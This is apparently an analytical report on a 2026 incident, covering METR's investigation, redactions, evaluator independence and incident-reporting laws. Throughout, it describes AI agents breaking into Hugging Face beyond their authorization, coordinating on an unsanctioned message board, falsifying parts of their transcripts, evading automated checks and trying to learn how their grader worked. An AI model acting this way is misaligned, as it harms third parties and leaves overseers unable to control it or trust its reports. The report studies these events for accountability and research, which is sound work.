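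The researchers then sampled another 100 messages. The AI agent found the exact action that had produced 93 of them. For six more it found the agent responsible, or the agent whose script had sent the message, but not the action itself. It could not trace the last one at all. (METR's detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so one of its rows is probably off by one. The difference is too small to matter here.)

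From this, METR concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The arithmetic is easy to check. Suppose that 5 per cent of messages had really come from agents outside the dataset. The chance that a random sample of 100 would include at most one such message is

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.037,

or slightly less than 4 per cent. If the missing share were 10 per cent, the chance would fall to about 3 in 10,000. The sample therefore makes a large gap very unlikely. The 95 per cent interval for 99 successes out of 100 starts at about 94.6 per cent, however, so "well over 95%" is a good best estimate but slightly more than the sample can guarantee by itself. METR's other figure, that it had "a bit over 90%" of the activity itself, rests on the 93 exact matches, for which the interval is about 86 to 97 per cent. A separate calculation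 supports this figure: METR estimated that technical resets had erased 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity.

A sample of 100 messages is too small to reveal much about rare events. One per cent of the 63,000 messages is 630, enough to contain an important plan. The sample was also drawn from messages rather than agents, so an agent that posted 500 messages was much more likely to appear in it than one that posted two, and an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board could not appear at all. Some agents also communicated by other routes. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned messages that passed through Artifactory. METR found this estimate consistent with what it had seen but did not investigate it carefully.

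### Whether the agents had altered the records

The agents had a reason to tamper with the evidence because they thought a grader would read it. Agents gained administrator control of Artifactory on 13 July, and by 19 July they controlled more of the system it ran on. They could therefore probably have edited or deleted messages on the message board before OpenAI made the first copy on 20 July.

METR searched the transcripts for attempts to delete messages and found several, none of which had succeeded. It thought the agents had little need to delete messages, and judged a significant alteration unlikely but possible. But its transcripts ended on 13 July, so it could not check the six days when deleting messages would have been easiest.

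The sampling described above cannot detect deletions either, because a deleted message is no longer on the board to be sampled. To find deletions, an investigator would have to start from the messages that agents wrote in their transcripts and check whether each one is still on the board. METR compiled a list of about 110,000 messages from the transcripts for a different purpose, far more than the board contained. METR thinks most of the excess consists of messages that agents tried and failed to post, along with some duplicates. This is plausible, since the board had a character limit. METR does not report using the list to look for deletions.

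Records from before 7 July are much less complete. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of Artifactory on 6 July and told the researchers that this had erased the agents' earlier messages. But OpenAI states in its technical report that it preserved the old server's storage. The messages were probably erased from the working system but kept in an archive that the researchers did not see. The researchers received only one transcript from that earlier period and otherwise relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical to the incident had happened between 26 June and 6 July.

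At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained small falsified parts, in which the record of a command or its result did not match what had happened. All the cases METR found were short and obvious tests. The count is a minimum, because the search missed at least one case the researchers already knew about, and more skilful falsifications would be harder to spot. METR argues that agents moving from crude tests to perfect concealment would have left intermediate cases, and it found none. This argument is reasonable for a group of agents that shared discoveries on a common board, but weaker for an agent that worked alone.

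Most transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, and none gave times for individual actions. The researchers estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to see the time. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by nine hours. The order of events over several hours is therefore reliable, but the order of two actions a minute apart may be wrong.

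### AI agents as analysts

The three researchers could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. The transcripts often ran to many millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Even at one million tokens each, they would contain roughly a billion words, which would take one person about thirty years to read full time. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, rated what they found, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers read and checked selected passages.

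The researchers caught several errors in the analysis. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when it drafted a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified records. The most telling error concerned an attacking agent that had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking label. The analysis agent described the episode without making clear that it was deceptive. The researchers asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, partly because other agents on the message board had approved it.

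METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, and that other errors probably remain. It also noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which could make the attackers look better intentioned or more impressive than they were.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so METR could not rule out that the model had misled it, although METR found no instance of this. Using a model from another company would have removed this worry, but probably would not have prevented ordinary mistakes.

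The errors affect some findings more than others. The count of about 1,200 agents using the message board came from a simple text search that anyone with the same files could repeat. The figure of about 700 attackers depends on a model's judgment of what counted as participating. Statements about motives depend on the model even more, because it had to interpret what the agents had written.

### What the chain of thought can show about motive

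The researchers asked their analysis agents to label the reasons given by 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour. Each agent could receive several labels. Ninety-seven cited getting information about the grader or access to it, 89 cited getting solutions or the records of other test runs, and 21 cited helping other agents. When asked to choose one main motive for each agent, the analysis agents chose the grader for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart.

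The agents' chains of thought gave much firmer evidence of what they knew. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Such passages make it hard to argue that the agents thought the attack was part of their assignment, and METR found no case in which an agent concluded that it was.

The agents could in principle have written such passages for show, but the evidence from 2026 is fairly encouraging. The agents expected a grader to read their transcripts but hardly seemed concerned that it might also read their reasoning. METR searched for signs that they were manipulating their chains of thought to fool the grader and found none, which it suggests may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning. OpenAI also reported that the models were "highly explicit"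 about their attempts at deception. In at least one falsified transcript, the agent noted in its reasoning that the recorded result was false, so the reasoning was a better guide to what had happened than the record of actions. But researchers find a falsification more easily when the agent has discussed it, so the known cases may overstate how candid agents are in their chains of thought.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5, however, suggests that a model's written reasoning may not reveal why it acted. The model was not necessarily hiding anything when it wrote that it was in a simulation, but the belief was convenient, and the text could not show how much it contributed to the attack. The same doubt applies to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They may have written about the grader because it motivated the attack, or because it gave them a respectable reason to do something that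 training had already made likely.

Investigators can partly check the agents' stated reasoning by comparing it with actions that hurt their own chances of passing. The agents already had the correct flags and did not submit them, which fits their stated worry about the grader. Some gave up their own chance of passing to collect information about the grader for the others, which an agent looking only for its own answer had no reason to do. A proper test would be to tell fresh copies of HPIM that nobody will read their transcripts and see whether they still attack. Nobody outside OpenAI could run that test. GPT-5.6 Sol remained available, but it accounted for only about one in twenty of the attackers.

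Chains of thought are weakest as evidence that something was absent. METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents tried to. The lack of warnings is observable in the agents' behaviour, but researchers can only guess why so few agents considered giving one, because the chains of thought contain almost nothing on the subject.

### Four claims compared

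OpenAI's first statements were brief. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as reporting "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". A blog post from the same week, *OpenAI and Hugging Face security incident* (2026), said the company had explained the attack as an attempt to get the test solutions. The technical report followed five weeks later, with a timeline from 20 April to 20 July.

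Hugging Face's account also became more detailed. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported "tens of thousands" of actions by the intruder, while eSecurity Planet wrote of thousands. Hugging Face later published a technical timeline of more than 17,000 reconstructed events, which the security company Elastic dates to 27 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the figure at about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days. By this time, OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's 23-page report, according to Fortune (2026), so agreement between the two companies' later accounts is weaker evidence than the matching credentials of 20 July.

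| Claim | OpenAI | Hugging Face | METR | What outsiders checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | July: "our models". August: two models, no total | One "AI agent system"; about 17,600 actions | About 1,200 on the board, about 700 in the attack | METR counted them in transcripts that OpenAI supplied |
| Motive | Finding solutions to the test | Server logs do not record motives | Mainly learning how the grader worked | METR read the reasoning but could not rerun the main model |
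| Concealment | Attempts to fool graders, with no effect on the logs that graders and monitors see | Many short-lived machines and a control system that kept moving | About 7% of transcripts partly falsified; frequent evasion of automated checks, rarely of humans | METR checked the transcripts; the conflict over the logs remains open |
| Period | First file on 20 April; Hugging Face compromised 11–13 July; OpenAI's own systems still under attack on 19 July | About four and a half days | 26 June to 13 July, almost all of it from 7 July | Nobody outside checked the months before or the week after |

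The numbers in the first row look inconsistent because Hugging Face counted actions on its servers, while METR counted agents. Hundreds of agents sharing tools and credentials could easily look like one system on those servers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report, attributed the attack primarily to the internal research model, which agrees with METR's estimate of 95 per cent.

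OpenAI and METR disagree mildly about the agents' motive. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", while METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the grader. OpenAI had reviewed METR's drafts and kept its own description. Most agents gave both reasons, so each account is partly right, but METR's better explains why agents that already had the correct flags carried on. If OpenAI is right, keeping the solutions out of reach would have removed most of the temptation to attack, whereas on METR's account the agents would still have had a reason to do so.

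The conflict over concealment is harder to reconcile. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs "that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but METR found false results in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements can be true if graders and monitors use a different log from the one METR received, but neither report mentions such a difference. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so it could not respond. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing a comparison of one of the 96 transcripts with the log its monitors saw. The two reports agree that there was little evidence of attempts to deceive people.

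Every later account gave a longer period for the activity. Four and a half days ending on 13 July would start around 9 July, close to the date on which OpenAI says its agents first tried to fetch material from Hugging Face for these tests. But the technical report also records agents using exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May, during unrelated work, so some of the early activity that Claims Journal reported in September was already public in August. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence connecting the events of 26 May to the July attack, and no outsider has tested this.

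OpenAI (2026) wrote in a 29 July update to its first statement that other outside advisers, including the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, were helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks and to third parties. This includes some of what METR left out. However, according to the technical report, OpenAI had retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, and the report does not specify which findings CrowdStrike confirmed or how. Readers can check METR's reasoning because METR published it, but they have only OpenAI's word for CrowdStrike's validation. METR also relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the break-in.

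OpenAI is also the only source on the origins of the behaviour. It reported that cheating, probing of infrastructure and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had all increased during training runs that contributed to HPIM, and that some of this behaviour had earned rewards. This is probably the most important evidence about the root cause, and it is more credible because it is against the company's interest. OpenAI also made two claims more favourable to the company. It said that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make such attacks over 100 times less likely. METR tested neither claim because its agreement excluded safeguards.

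Outsiders also did not examine what OpenAI's staff knew and when. The technical report's introduction dates the detection of suspicious activity to 19 July, but later pages give earlier dates. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents set up their new message board the next day. The company concedes that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but it does not say who decided to continue or what those people had been told.

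## Access, redaction and the independence of investigators

OpenAI allowed METR to investigate seven questions about the Hugging Face attack, none of which concerned what the company's staff knew beforehand. An outside investigator without legal powers depends on an agreement with the company, whose terms largely determine what the public will learn. The company chooses the investigator, agrees with it on which questions to ask and which records to open, and usually keeps some right to remove material from the report.

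### How investigators and companies negotiate

On 28 July 2026, the day before OpenAI agreed to the visit, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. It wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI's terms excluded examining the training, and the model behind most of the attack was no longer available. METR probably accepted because the alternative was no outside investigation.

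Companies have a legitimate reason to set limits. They fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors, and investigators sometimes need those same secrets to judge a model's risks. Reuters described the resulting negotiations in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published in The Indian Express. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October.

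Both companies disputed this description. Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. For new firms, it reserved the right to approve reports. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve full texts, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters relied on anonymous sources for its account of the talks, but it also saw a contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. OpenAI's reply is compatible with such a clause, since a company could still decide which parts of a report are confidential without approving the whole text.

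The parties also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators, and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. An observer might prevent leaks, but staff would be less willing to admit mistakes with a colleague in the room. A ban on working at two companies would further shrink the small pool of qualified people. METR has published its principles as *Our approach to working with AI companies*. On 14 October it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators had already issued minimum conditions in a public letter in September, which also calls for protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it.

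### What the agreements allow

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed whether agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the joint public report, although they saw a draft a week before publication and METR made minor edits in response. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

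To get this cooperation, METR let companies withdraw silently until they had approved the release of their information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether only four companies took part or a fifth dropped out. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is more useful for judging the industry than for finding out which company had the weakest controls.

Anthropic announced more generous terms on 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The six have the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier examine a narrow question and need Anthropic's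 approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and need no approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may publicly challenge. The top tier adds much more access but carries similar publication rights. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. METR has reviewed two other sections of it.

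CNA reports that METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. UA.News instead says that Anthropic may redact these categories, which would be a weaker restriction because METR could at least read the material. Excluding privileged information could matter a great deal after an incident. Companies often investigate through their lawyers, as OpenAI did when it retained CrowdStrike, and this may keep some of the most useful records from outside investigators.

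Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to regulators placing permanent inspectors in large banks. But a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors, whereas METR works at Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation.

OpenAI's first agreements of this kind are narrower. It signed them on 16 November with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, as the blogger thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo, which is assessing whether models could covertly work against their developer, is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to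 attest.

METR had asked to study OpenAI's internal incidents, citing the Hugging Face attack as its example. For the first phase, OpenAI agreed only to a study of misbehaviour in its largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September, but thezvi argues that these terms fall well short of that pledge because the evaluators cannot see the company's internal messages and can speak only to certain staff.

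Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed made the same complaint and argued that the structure would make it easy for the company to hide things. They had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. They may well hold a grievance, but the published scope supports at least part of their criticism. OpenAI reportedly said it dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an investigator.

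| Investigation | What investigators can see | Company's control over the text | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Internal models, raw chains of thought, information on monitoring | Decides which of its non-public details appear; no approval of the public report | Companies could withdraw silently |
| The Hugging Face report | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board, nine interviews | Can redact non-public information | Seven agreed questions; no access to the main model |
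| Anthropic, lowest tier | Material on a narrow question | Must approve publication | The company can block an unwelcome report |
| Anthropic, middle tier | More information | Can require redactions, which evaluators may dispute in public | Less access than employees have |
| Anthropic, top tier | Roughly what its risk assessment teams see | Similar to the middle tier | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
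| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems | Can ask for redactions of confidential evidence | Employees' statements need an attestation or independent proof |

METR's inquiry into Anthropic's own four incidents has a separate agreement, with broader terms than the one for Hugging Face. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the inquiry on 9 September, they ended in early November.

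METR does not appear to have published its findings. A list of updates on its website did not include them on 23 November, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the Hugging Face report, which METR did publish. Anthropic's own explanation of why Claude attacked real companies is still the only detailed one.

### Redaction summary statements

METR uses a "redaction summary statement" to tell readers how much the redactions in a report matter. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. If a company has removed important evidence, METR publishes a "qualified" statement. These statements let readers see whether the public evidence is roughly what METR relied on.

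Whether METR qualifies its statement depends on how important it considers the removed material, which it acknowledged is a subjective judgment. It also acknowledged that companies had removed several interesting details supporting its main claims, and that it had not qualified the statement as a result. An unqualified statement therefore means that METR thought its conclusions could stand without the missing material, even if some of that material was interesting.

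METR and Redwood gave a similar assurance about the Hugging Face report. They had changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. Readers can infer that the main findings survived, but not whether an earlier draft was harsher. The investigators could have shown this by publishing a list of the changes, with confidential parts redacted.

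A redaction statement also covers only material that the investigators have seen. METR could not have warned readers about the meaning of a document that OpenAI never gave it. Readers therefore need a separate account of the requests that the company refused.

### The November assessment of Anthropic

METR issued a heavily qualified statement on 5 November 2026 in an assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. The case shows how an investigator can be free to publish a conclusion but not most of the reasons for it, although the assessment did not concern an incident.

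METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on their training, and let it interview researchers. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

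METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic had also refused a small number of METR's requests for data. METR told readers that they would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". The full redaction statement appears in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint on uncutnews.ch. METR wrote in the statement that it had been free to publish its overall conclusions about risk. It also provided a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

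The redactions affected some conclusions much more than others. The estimate of acceleration had some public support from benchmark scores. In METR's main analysis, these had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other plausible assumptions about task difficulty gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, so even this estimate depends a good deal on judgment.

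Outsiders are less able to judge what caused the acceleration, because they cannot see some of the evidence METR used to weigh the other explanations. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. It also found no sign of a major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information. Readers have almost no way to improve on that judgment because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

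Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a serious defence, because publishing such details could worsen the risk that METR was assessing. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because outsiders cannot check whether each redacted passage would have helped a competitor.

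Anthropic's public and private wording also differed. In August, the company told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the report's figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

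The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, which was also below two, but it left out how close to two the estimate was and how uncertain the company felt. An account of an incident can mislead in the same way. A company might truthfully report that it found no evidence of stolen data without adding that half of the relevant logs were missing. Somebody has to compare the public and private versions to notice such an omission. Anthropic's agreement allowed METR to do this and to publish what it found.

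Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, had written *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity in September (Cotra, 2026). She argued that evidence matters so much because the study of how humans might lose control of AI is too young to have settled methods. Companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could simply verify or reject. If she is right, a verdict without its evidence is worth less here than in accounting, because two competent investigators could read the same evidence differently. METR's own team did not entirely agree on the acceleration figure.

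### The dispute over METR's independence

Critics of METR mostly accept that its staff are honest, but they object to its dependence on the companies it evaluates. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that companies control the access evaluators depend on, and that evaluators know this access "comes at a cost". Some early readers of the Hugging Face report argued that nobody should call it independent, because OpenAI could redact it, stop providing free computing, and decline to invite METR back after the next incident.

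METR has largely conceded that its interest in future access affects its reporting. In the Frontier Risk Report, it wrote that its need for good relationships with companies had led it to offer the silent exit and to set a "relatively high bar" for contesting redactions. It had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR and Redwood similarly wrote that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. METR stood by its conclusions in both cases.

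Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is normal editing. It becomes a bias if an investigator holds criticism to a stricter standard than praise, and readers cannot check whether METR did this because they never see the claims it left out.

The financial objection is weaker. METR takes no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments, raised over six months. The free computing for the Hugging Face investigation was worth about $400,000, less than one per cent of that. METR also uses free computing for its other research, so the total is higher, but it could probably pay for an investigation of this size itself. Only OpenAI can provide access to its transcripts, which gives it far more leverage than the free computing does.

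Critics have also pointed to personal connections. The foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project. The foundation's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. The link is old and indirect, and METR now has many other donors. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and says it discloses any conflict it cannot remove. But AI safety is a small field in which evaluators and company staff often know each other, and a rule about donations does little to limit the influence of friendship or the hope of a future job. Other evaluators face the same problem. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor, although Goodfire is said to have turned OpenAI down.

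METR is also small. Its website lists 25 technical staff, and six METR employees now have desks at Anthropic. If governments and the public rely on one such group to examine several companies, its reports may all miss the same kinds of problems.

METR's record is the best evidence that companies have not captured it. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR drew partly on non-public material that Anthropic had supplied for an earlier review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. This material included five passages missing from the public version of the report METR examined in that earlier review, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen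 questions. A captured evaluator would hardly have used this access to reject Anthropic's main argument. METR has also publicly reported new vulnerabilities that its researchers found in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents.

These examples show that METR will publish unwelcome conclusions. They are less informative about smaller choices of emphasis, which METR admits its relationships affected. Any bias probably favours the companies, so METR's criticisms deserve somewhat more trust than its reassurances. For instance, its finding that the agents had falsified about 7 per cent of the Hugging Face transcripts is stronger evidence than its judgment that they had probably not altered the message board much.

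A dishonest company would be harder to investigate than one that only wants to protect confidential information. In its 2025 review of an Anthropic safety report, METR relied on existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR cautioned that its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review. Documents that a company wrote before it knew about an investigation are the hardest to tailor, so an investigator should ask for them first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a goal of closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Employee-like access could help considerably, because the METR team can look for documents that nobody has selected for it.

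### What readers can infer from a redaction

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom developed the argument that withholding information suggests it is unfavorable. The argument applies, for example, when a seller knows a product's quality and can prove it to buyers at no cost.

Suppose that a company holds one document about an incident. The document could show that the company's conduct was anywhere from 1 (blameless) to 5 (reckless), and readers consider each grade equally likely. If the company publishes nothing, readers will at first assume the average, 3. A company with a grade of 1 or 2 would rather publish and be believed. Once readers realise this, they will infer from silence a grade of 3, 4 or 5, with an average of 4, so a company with a 3 now has reason to publish too. Readers will then infer a 4 or 5, so a company with a 4 publishes as well.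 In the end, only a company with a 5 has nothing to gain from publishing, and readers can treat silence as an admission of recklessness. Economists call this unravelling.

Readers can infer from a company's silence that it is at fault only if they know the document exists, publishing it would not harm the company, and they can verify what the company publishes. If the document contains genuine trade secrets, publication would harm even a blameless company, which may therefore also prefer to keep quiet.

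How much this weakens the inference depends on how common such secrets are. Take 1,000 passages in incident reports, of which 200 contain bad news about a company's conduct and 800 do not. Assume the worst, that the company redacts all 200. If it has no other reason to redact, then every redaction hides bad news. But if half of the other 800 passages contain real trade secrets, it redacts another 400. Only 200 of the 600 redactions, or one in three, now hide bad news. More generally, if a share *s* of the harmless passages contains trade secrets, the chance that a redaction hides bad news is

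0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*s*).

This is 71 per cent when *s* is 0.1. When *s* is 1, it falls to 20 per cent, the same as for a random passage, so readers learn nothing from the redaction.

An investigator who has read the text behind the redactions can restore some of the lost information by flagging the redactions that seem important. In the example of 600 redactions, 200 hide bad news, or one in three. If the investigator flags 80 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others, 400 redactions are left without a flag, and only 40 of them, or one in ten, hide bad news. If the investigator wants to keep the company's goodwill and flags only half of the bad ones, 100 of the 460 unflagged redactions hide bad news, or about 22 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why METR's threshold for qualifying a statement matters, since an investigator's reluctance to complain can double the chance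 that an unflagged redaction hides bad news.

The redactions in the November assessment are only modest evidence that Anthropic was hiding something worse. Details of what makes AI research faster are plausibly very valuable to competitors. METR had also read the redacted evidence before it reached its conclusion, which was unflattering to a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown. Readers have more reason to be suspicious of Anthropic's refusal to give METR some data, because nobody outside the company could tell whether that data mattered. But METR described the refusals as few, and trade secrets might explain them too.

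Readers cannot draw conclusions from an investigator's withdrawal if they never hear about it. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, by contrast, allows refusals to be made public. If OpenAI declines to confirm something its employees told Apollo, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can still withhold the information, but it risks making readers wonder why.

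## What governments are told and what they can compel

Unlike METR, which has to negotiate for access, governments can require companies to report incidents, and some public bodies can demand documents and sworn testimony under threat of penalties. Yet the public learned about the Hugging Face attack from the two companies involved, and the first known subpoenas from American authorities came weeks after OpenAI and METR published their reports.

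### Reporting laws in California, New York and Europe

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Recipient | Power to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, any suitable authority | The office must review reports; the Attorney General can seek penalties |
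| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Categories close to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Attorney General can seek penalties |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | "Serious incidents", including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |

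California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers must report four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
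2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Lawmakers chose this narrow scope. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, changes to the bill included limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

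State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told lawmakers on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

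The attack clearly falls outside the first three categories, since nobody was hurt and nobody has estimated the damage at anywhere near $1 billion. The fourth is harder to rule out. METR found that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts and often evaded automated checks. OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests arguably does not apply. Whether the fourth category applies then depends on whether the deception showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which the law does not define further.

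Snow gave his view 16 days before METR published the evidence of falsified transcripts. At the same hearing, OpenAI's witness said the company was still finishing its investigation and could not yet give "a categorical legal or policy classification", according to a transcript from CalMatters. If the 15 days ran from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the deadline was 4 August and had already passed by the hearing. A developer that needs more than 15 days to understand an incident must either report it before knowing whether the law applies or risk missing the deadline.

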